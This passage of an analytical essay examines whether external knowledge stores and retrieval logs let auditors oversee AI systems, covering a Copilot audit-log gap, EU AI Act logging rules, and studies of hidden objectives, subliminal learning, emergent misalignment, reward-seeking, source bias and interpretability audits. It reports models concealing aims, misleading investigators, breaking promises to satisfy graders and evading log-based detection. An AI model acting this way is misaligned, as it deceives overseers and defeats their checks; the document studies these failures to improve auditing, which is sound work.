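However, approving a site doesn't mean approving everything on it. YouTube and Reddit were among the ten most-cited domains in that survey, and anyone can post on them. Liu and colleagues found that, on average, ordinary users could publish on 8.2 of each product's ten most-cited domains. Ranking by use also puts a record about an obscure supplier near the bottom of the list, even if one payment depends on it.

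Checking records as they arrive seems more promising to me. If a store gains 1,000 records a day, one person can read them in under three hours, and the operator can require a named author and a source for each. This wouldn't catch a convincing forgery, but investigators could start from the author and source listed. Such checking isn't practical when software extracts millions of records at once from the whole of Wikipedia.

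### Copilot summaries missing from the audit log

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, answers questions from a company's own files and emails, so it is closer to a private knowledge store than web search is. When an employee asks it to summarise a file, Microsoft's audit log is supposed to record that Copilot read the file for that employee.

On July 4, 2025, Zack Korman, the chief technology officer of the security company Pistachio, noticed that entries were missing from Copilot's audit log. He was testing a product that relied on the log and wasn't looking for a flaw. According to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, anyone could cause the problem by asking Copilot to summarise a file without linking to it. Copilot produced the summary, but no entry appeared in the log.

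Korman doesn't report that Copilot opened files the employee had no right to read, so the permission filter may have worked correctly. But employees often have legitimate access to files that they shouldn't take with them when they leave. Someone about to join a competitor could have had Copilot summarise several confidential plans, and an investigator who later searched the log would have found no record of it.

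Microsoft rated the flaw "important", one level below "critical", and told Korman a full fix would be out on August 17. It declined to issue a CVE number, the public identifier for a security flaw, saying customers would get the fix automatically and didn't need to do anything. It also told Korman it had no plans to notify customers. heise online's *AI assistant* adds that another researcher, Michael Bargury, had shown the problem publicly in August 2024, a year before the fix.

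Microsoft's reasoning makes sense for installing the fix, but an automatic update can't restore log entries that Copilot never created. A hospital that uses the log to show who read patients' files, or a company that presents it as evidence in court, would want to know that entries may be missing.

#### Where to write the log

Korman's account doesn't give the technical cause. When Copilot left out the link, the log entry was missing too, so the entry apparently depended on something in Copilot's reply. I therefore think the storage layer, the software that holds the files and hands over their contents, should write the log. After the permission check, it would write an entry with the time, the user, the assistant and the file, and release the passage to the model only once the log has saved that entry.

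The system logs each access before the model reads anything, so no prompt can prevent the log entry. This applies the security principle of complete mediation to logging. The entry should name the assistant as well as the user, because an employee who asks for a summary of a file hasn't opened it. Korman and Microsoft agree that the log should distinguish the assistant's access from the user's.

One drawback of this design is that the assistant can't read any files while the log is down. Assistants also often search a separate index that holds copies of the text, so searches of that index have to go through the same steps. The log also becomes very large. If 10,000 employees each ask ten questions a day and each search returns 23 passages, it grows by 2.3 million entries a day. People could look up one file or one employee in a log that size, but they would need software to notice unusual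 activity.

#### Other flaws in Copilot

In early 2026, Microsoft confirmed that Copilot had been summarising emails labelled confidential in users' Sent and Drafts folders, despite company policies that should have excluded them. The emails were labelled correctly, but the check failed for those two folders. The OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* describes a flaw from June 2026, since patched, that could have let attackers use specially made links to steal emails and login codes.

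Reports like these show that a failure can happen, but not how often. Researchers look hardest at popular products, and companies don't have to publish every flaw they fix. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218*, which covers the missing log entries, lists only one report, Korman's own. Even Microsoft's customers may be unable to count the affected summaries, because the log entries for them are missing. An independent record of what the storage layer released would have given customers something to compare with the log.

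### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be technically able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. These include many systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a place at a school. A general office assistant or an AI search engine normally falls outside this category, unless a company uses it for such a purpose.

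The log must help people identify risks, monitor the system after release and check how it operates. Providers and the organisations that use the systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. When adopted in 2024, the Act set August 2, 2026 as the starting date for the listed uses. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to December 2, 2027 at the latest, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

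The Act specifies what logs must contain only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. These logs must record when each use began and ended, which reference database the system searched, which input led to a match, and who verified the result, so they are fairly close to a retrieval log. For other high-risk systems, the provider must work out which events to log to serve the stated purposes.

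If a hiring tool retrieves five records about an applicant and recommends rejection, Article 12 doesn't expressly require the log to contain those records, the request the model wrote, or the records ranked sixth and lower. A provider could reasonably conclude that it needs to log the five records to identify risks, and technical standards may settle the question. The article doesn't require the provider to find out whether the records influenced the recommendation or whether the model relied on something in its weights. If the applicant complains after eight months, the organisation may already have deleted the log.

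## Experiments on values and skills that stay in the weights

Complete logs of requests and records, a fully reviewed store, and faithful citations would show an auditor exactly what the model had read, but how the model uses it would still depend on the weights. The weights determine which questions the model looks up, which record it relies on when two conflict, what it leaves out, what it can do without looking anything up, and which goals it pursues.

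For example, a bank's assistant might answer customers from a store of fund descriptions. A customer with $50,000 asks which of two funds to choose for the next 20 years. One record describes an index fund that charges 0.2% a year. The other describes the bank's own fund, which has an award-winning team and charges 1.4%. The bank tries two models, and both request the same two records. Model A recommends the index fund because it is much cheaper. Model B recommends the bank's fund because of the team and doesn't mention fees. If both funds earn 5% a year before fees, the customer ends up with about $127,700 in the index fund or $101,400 in the bank's.

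The two retrieval logs are identical, and everything Model B wrote is true. Its citation is also faithful, because the praise for the team came from the record. To find the problem, an auditor has to test the advice, for example by swapping the names of the two funds and checking whether the recommendation follows the bank's name or the lower fee.

None of the experiments below used a model that keeps its facts in a store, so applying their results to one is an inference. That inference seems fairly safe for values and habits, because the masked loss of a limited memory model excludes only the facts returned from the store, and training still shapes everything else. The strength of each effect is less certain, because existing limited memory models are far smaller than most of the models tested.

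### Deciding what to look up

In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) gave five commercial models a search tool and 400 multiple-choice questions. Half the questions asked for widely known facts, and half asked for details from news stories of November 17 and 18, 2025, which the models had presumably not seen in training. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on at least 90% of the news questions and about 1% of the others. Mistral Small searched on only 20% of the news questions, and on most of the rest it chose "not enough information".

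A retrieval log would be nearly empty for the common questions, which is reasonable because searching costs money. But the decision to search also depended on wording. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast scored about 0.84 when a news question contained a hint such as a year or the word "recent", and about 0.58 when it didn't. The score ranges from −1 to 1 and rewards searching and then answering correctly. The study was small and ran each question only once. More expensive models can also fail to search. On *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that require outside evidence, 40.1% of the failed runs of OpenAI's o3 Pro contained no tool call.

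### Choosing between records

Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, tested 12 models as agents that search for products, hotels and research papers. They compared pairs of results in which one item met one more of the user's requirements than the other, and counted the cases in which the agent selected only one of them. They rotated the order of the results to cancel the effect of position. The models preferred some sites and avoided others. Ten preferred Booking.com, for example, and half avoided Expedia. When the worse item came from a site the model preferred and the better one from a site it avoided, the model typically chose the worse item 68% of the time. With the sites reversed, it chose the worse item 2% of the time.

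Agents also chose the same item more often when the researchers relabelled it with a preferred site's name, so the name itself has an effect. A log would list the items and sites without showing anything wrong. The preference appears only across thousands of choices, which an operator could compare by keeping the answers along with the log. The comparison might show that an office assistant favours the sales department's documents over the legal department's.

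When records contradict each other, models also rank the sources. In *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), 11 of 13 models preferred information from governments and newspapers over information from social media users and other individuals. This rule is often sensible, but the operator didn't write it and won't find it in the store.

A model also has to weigh a record against its own knowledge. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) gave four recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, unreliable search results on 90 questions. When the models saw an unreliable answer, they adopted it 49 to 59% of the time, and still did so 33 to 40% of the time on questions they had answered correctly without a search. The log contains the same search result whether the model adopts or rejects it.

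### Unsafe answers from harmless documents

One experiment comes close to the bank example, because several models answered from the same documents. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, put 5,592 harmful questions to 11 models with and without retrieval. The store was English Wikipedia, cut into about 20 million paragraphs. The word-matching formula BM25 chose five paragraphs for each question, whichever model was going to answer, so the models' retrieval logs would have been identical. Software then judged whether each answer was unsafe. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers for five of the models:

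| Model | No documents | Harmless documents | At least one harmful document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.3 | 7.8 | 26.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3 | 7.9 | 31.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.8 |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 11.4 | 38.3 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 20.5 | 35.0 | 73.9 |

Only 5.3% of the retrieved sets contained harmful material, and 82% of Llama-3-8B's unsafe answers came from harmless paragraphs. Llama-3-8B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were equally safe without documents, but when given the same harmless paragraphs, Llama-3-8B was 11 times as likely as Claude 3.5 Sonnet to give an unsafe answer.

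An and colleagues read a sample of these answers and found two causes. The model sometimes used harmless information for a harmful purpose. For example, it drew on a text about police GPS trackers to give advice on escaping a pursuit. It also often added knowledge from its weights, even when the prompt told it to use only the documents. The researchers suspect that safety training, which mostly covers questions without documents, carries over poorly to summarising sources.

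A reviewer of the store would have found an ordinary article about police work. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may do better, but the differences between models in this test came from their weights.

### Models with hidden objectives

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit supposed quirks in the software that scores answers during training, such as higher scores for recipes that contain chocolate, and then to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams tried to find this aim without being told what it was. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three succeeded. Those three questioned the model, inspected its weights and searched its training data, which included documents describing the quirks. The fourth team, which failed, could only send the model messages.

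If the model had taken its recipes from a store, the log might have listed an ordinary soup recipe. An auditor could have noticed the added chocolate by comparing the logged recipe with the answer, but could not have learned from either why it was there.

Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test with an AI investigator in place of the human teams. They trained copies of Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Two ways of training each behaviour and two ways of training the model not to admit it produced 56 models. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times and ended each attempt with ten guesses. The right answer was among its guesses in 35.5% of attempts when it used ordinary chat, and in 58.0% when it used the best tool, in which another model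 wrote many different text openings for the tested model to continue.

Auditing the store would probably be less effective than chatting with the model at finding its preference for Russia. Every record about a gas pipeline could be accurate, and the model could request the same records a neutral model would. The bias would be in what the model emphasised and omitted.

### Traits that spread through training

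A developer can also give a model a trait without meaning to. Cloud and colleagues discovered one way in 2025, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) and *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) describe the main experiment:

1. Researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it is obsessed with an animal, such as cats.
2. The teacher continues sequences of numbers, such as "845, 778, 982".
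3. A filter removes outputs in the wrong format, which were 23 to 38% of the total in Cloud and colleagues' experiments.
4. Another copy of the same model, the student, trains on the remaining numbers.
5. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal, and it often names the teacher's.

Cloud and colleagues trained a student model on numbers generated by a teacher that loved owls, and the student then chose the owl as its favorite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%. A person reading the numbers would find no reference to owls. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that shuffling the numbers destroys the effect, so the trait seems to depend on their exact statistical pattern.

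Researchers disagree about when this happens. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that it is most reliable when teacher and student come from the same model. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to the small adapters that researchers often use to fine-tune models with less compute. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that neither these adapters nor a shared starting point is necessary.

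The effect requires training, so a model wouldn't pick up a trait this way by reading a record while it answers. The effect still matters for knowledge stores because developers use other models to prepare the core's training text. For example, GPT-5 mini wrote the paragraphs that taught KARLA to query its knowledge base. Nobody has shown a trait spreading by this route, but even a complete review of the finished store couldn't rule it out.

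Training a model on one narrow task can also change its behaviour much more widely, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the answers contained insecure code but didn't mention the flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to a selected set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, for instance saying that AI should enslave humans. The same code didn't have this effect when the user in the examples requested insecure code for a security class. The model had apparently learned something about the intention behind the code as well as the code itself.

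*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting behaviour as broad but uneven across questions, so a few spot checks could miss it, and an audit of the knowledge store might miss it entirely. If a company fine-tuned its assistant on flawed code, the records about sick leave would stay the same, and an employee's question about them could produce the same lookup as before.

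### Models that try to please the grader

Ordinary training can also give a model an aim its developers didn't choose. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied models that try to satisfy the grader, the software that scores their work. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training.

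They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other's, these preferences are swapped. Both copies then did a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

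The two copies differed in a belief held in their weights. They did the same task, so a log of the files they read could easily have looked the same. If the belief had been in a store, an operator could have found and corrected it. But correcting a record wouldn't remove the tendency to act on such beliefs, which, measured as a gap, grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training.

### Skills learned from many documents

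A harmful skill is difficult to remove by deleting records because it doesn't seem to come from particular documents. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used influence functions to estimate how 5 million training documents affected the answers of two Cohere models. For each model, they used 40 factual questions, such as the height of Mount Everest, and 40 mathematical ones, such as calculating (7 − 4) × 7 or the slope of a line.

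Unlike with the factual questions, the 500 most influential documents for a mathematical question almost never included its answer, even when the answer appeared elsewhere in the sample. A document that influenced one slope question tended to have a similar influence on slope questions with different numbers. For most of these questions, several of the top 100 documents gave code or a formula for calculating a slope. Individual documents also mattered less than for the factual questions. The models had apparently learned a method from many examples.

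Sindlinger and colleagues found that influence functions can mislead. Ruis and colleagues checked theirs by removing the most influential documents from a fine-tuning set and training again, which lowered accuracy more than removing random documents did. But their questions were much simpler than the tasks models do now.

Later research suggests that models can learn skills from data that contains no facts about the world, so a reviewer searching that data for dangerous facts would find none. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) first trained models on abstract, structured data and found that they then learned language, code and mathematics better. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) found that training on such data creates structures in the weights that help with later tasks.

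If an assistant finds a security flaw in a program, its log might list the pages it retrieved from a programming manual. The auditor could delete the manual, but much of the assistant's ability to recognise a flaw would remain in its weights.

### Would a core with few facts do less harm?

Supporters of external stores can reply that a core with few facts is less dangerous whatever its aims. This seems only partly true, given the two causes of unsafe answers that An and colleagues identify. Such a core would have little knowledge to add to the documents, which should prevent some unsafe answers. But it could still turn the article on GPS trackers into advice on escaping the police, because that requires only the ability to understand and apply a text.

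It isn't clear how much of the problem would remain. Llama-3-8B seldom answered ordinary questions from memory when it was given documents. It answered 65.2% correctly with the right paragraphs and only 0.3% with random ones. It still gave many unsafe answers, but An and colleagues found signs that it used its memory more freely once it treated a question as safe.

The reply is most convincing for harms that depend on rare information, such as the details of making a pathogen. Even then, the permission filter has to withhold that information, because a model that never learned a dangerous topic can still use a text about it in the prompt. Other harms need hardly any facts. For example, two of the hidden behaviours in AuditBench are constant flattery and encouraging users to become emotionally attached, and a core with very little factual knowledge could do both.

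### Query logs as evidence of aims

A log of requests can also provide evidence of what a model is trying to do, much as a search history can for a person. Højmark and colleagues found that o3 versions searched for the grading script or opened it in up to a third of runs on tests designed to detect reward-seeking. If a model does this in a third of its runs, the chance that ten independent runs contain no such request is (2/3) to the power of 10, or 1.7%. A log of file access would therefore expose such a model quickly, provided that other models rarely open the same files. (Programmers often have good reasons to read tests.)

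Auditors learn much less from logs when the model's aim doesn't require an unusual request. Model B in the bank example needed only the two records that an honest adviser would read. Højmark and colleagues also report that Anthropic monitored the internal values of Claude Opus 4.8 during training and found signs of grader awareness in around 5% of sampled episodes, even where the model never mentioned grading. That awareness would affect a retrieval log only if it changed what the model requested.

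Inferring what a model believes from what it requests is also risky. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) reports that agents often keep querying a source after judging it useless. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) planted a misleading page at the top of the search results, and the accuracy of all six models it tested fell sharply. Yet GPT-5 averaged 6.61 tool calls with the planted page and 6.45 without it, so an auditor who counted requests would hardly have noticed the problem.

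Developers could also make the log less informative by training against it. If they penalise a model whenever it opens the grading script, the model may stop opening it but still tailor its answers to the grader.

### Values written into the store

In *QNR prospects are important for AI alignment research*, Drexler suggests that a store could hold values as well as facts. AI systems would read laws, court records, fiction and philosophy, and build detailed models of what people want, including where they disagree. Agents would consult these models when choosing what to do, and people could correct the models as they would other records in the store.

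Han, Yeom and Kim (2026), in *IREA*, tested a simple version of this with short written norms. In one example, someone avoids a friend who keeps treating them badly, and the relevant norm is about keeping distance from disrespectful friends. On 1,466 moral dilemmas, Qwen2.5-7B judged 57.8% correctly without a norm and 79.0% with the right one. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a norm for each dilemma, which may have made the task easier than it would be in practice.

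Finding the right norm was harder than using it. Ordinary retrieval ranked the right norm first only 21% of the time, since a story about unanswered phone calls may share few words with a general rule about friendship. Accuracy with the top-ranked norm was 63.8%. Han and colleagues then had a model rewrite each story and norm as a situation and a behaviour. This raised the retrieval rate from 21% to 35%, and accuracy reached 71.9% when the model read the top ten norms.

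An auditor could use a retrieval log to check whether the model had the right norm, and so distinguish a failed search from a bad judgement. Even with the right norm, the model misjudged 21% of the dilemmas.

If there are only a few rules, an operator can put them into every prompt and avoid the search. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MedConstBench*, did this with three sets of ethical rules for medical questions and tested ten models. On 400 clinical dilemmas, rules based on guidance from the World Health Organization worked best for eight of the models. They raised the score of Yi-1.5-34B from 1.69 to 1.82 out of 2, but lowered that of Llama-3-8B from 1.57 to 1.25. The models read the same rules, so the different results came from their weights. (Other models did the scoring, so small differences may not mean much.)

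Training can make models better at following written values. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) taught models to reason about principles they hadn't seen in training, and the improvement extended to medicine and finance. But this ability is in the weights. If a model followed everything in the store, anyone who could edit the store could set its values. The trained models resisted principles written to make them misbehave, and this resistance must also come from the weights.

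The o3 experiment shows most clearly why written values aren't enough. The late version that broke its promise 87% of the time had trained on documents that described OpenAI's leadership as preferring honesty. A record in a store would have given it much the same information. Under Drexler's proposal, an agent could look up what people want, but training still has to make the agent act on it.

### Methods that look inside the model

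Researchers can also examine the model directly. Most methods analyze activations, the temporary values that the weights produce as the model processes text. For example, a sparse autoencoder is a separate network that splits activations into features that people can often label.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) examines four open models. After harmful fine-tuning, persona features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation became stronger. Adjusting single features made normal models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and brought misaligned models almost back to normal.

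Subliminal traits can be similarly simple inside the model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that removing one direction from the activations eliminated nearly all of the effect. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identified the trait from the changes that fine-tuning had made to the weights. The method didn't use the training data, so it could detect a trait that a person reading that data would miss. However, it required the original model for comparison, which an outside auditor of a commercial system may not have.

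AuditBench is a harder test because the investigator wasn't told what behaviour to look for. The results depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the models. For models that learned the behaviour from documents and were trained less strongly against confessing, tools that use activations raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. For models trained more strongly against confessing, its success rate was 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points lower with these tools than with ordinary chat alone.

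Individual cases varied even more. For one of the models that were secretly sceptical of AI regulation, the investigator discovered the scepticism in 1 of 16 attempts using chat, 8 using a sparse autoencoder, and 14 using an activation oracle, a model that describes activations in words. A method meant to make models more honest reduced overall success to 22.3%, partly because the models misled the investigator by admitting to faults they didn't have.

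Developers already use such methods on their leading models. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's work on Claude Fable 5, which found that the model internally distinguished training tasks by how easy they were to cheat on. Shifting its activations away from the representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training score. Finding one aim this way doesn't rule out others. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that behaviours implanted by a short fine-tuning run may be easier to find than those that develop gradually.

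Many operators can't use these methods. A company that rents a model through an API can give an auditor its whole store and every log, but not the weights. The auditor can still question the model, and AuditBench's three most successful tools didn't use activations. But those tools required either control over how the model's reply began or a way to send it text outside the usual chat format, which a commercial service may not allow. Swapping the names of the bank's two funds requires no special access.
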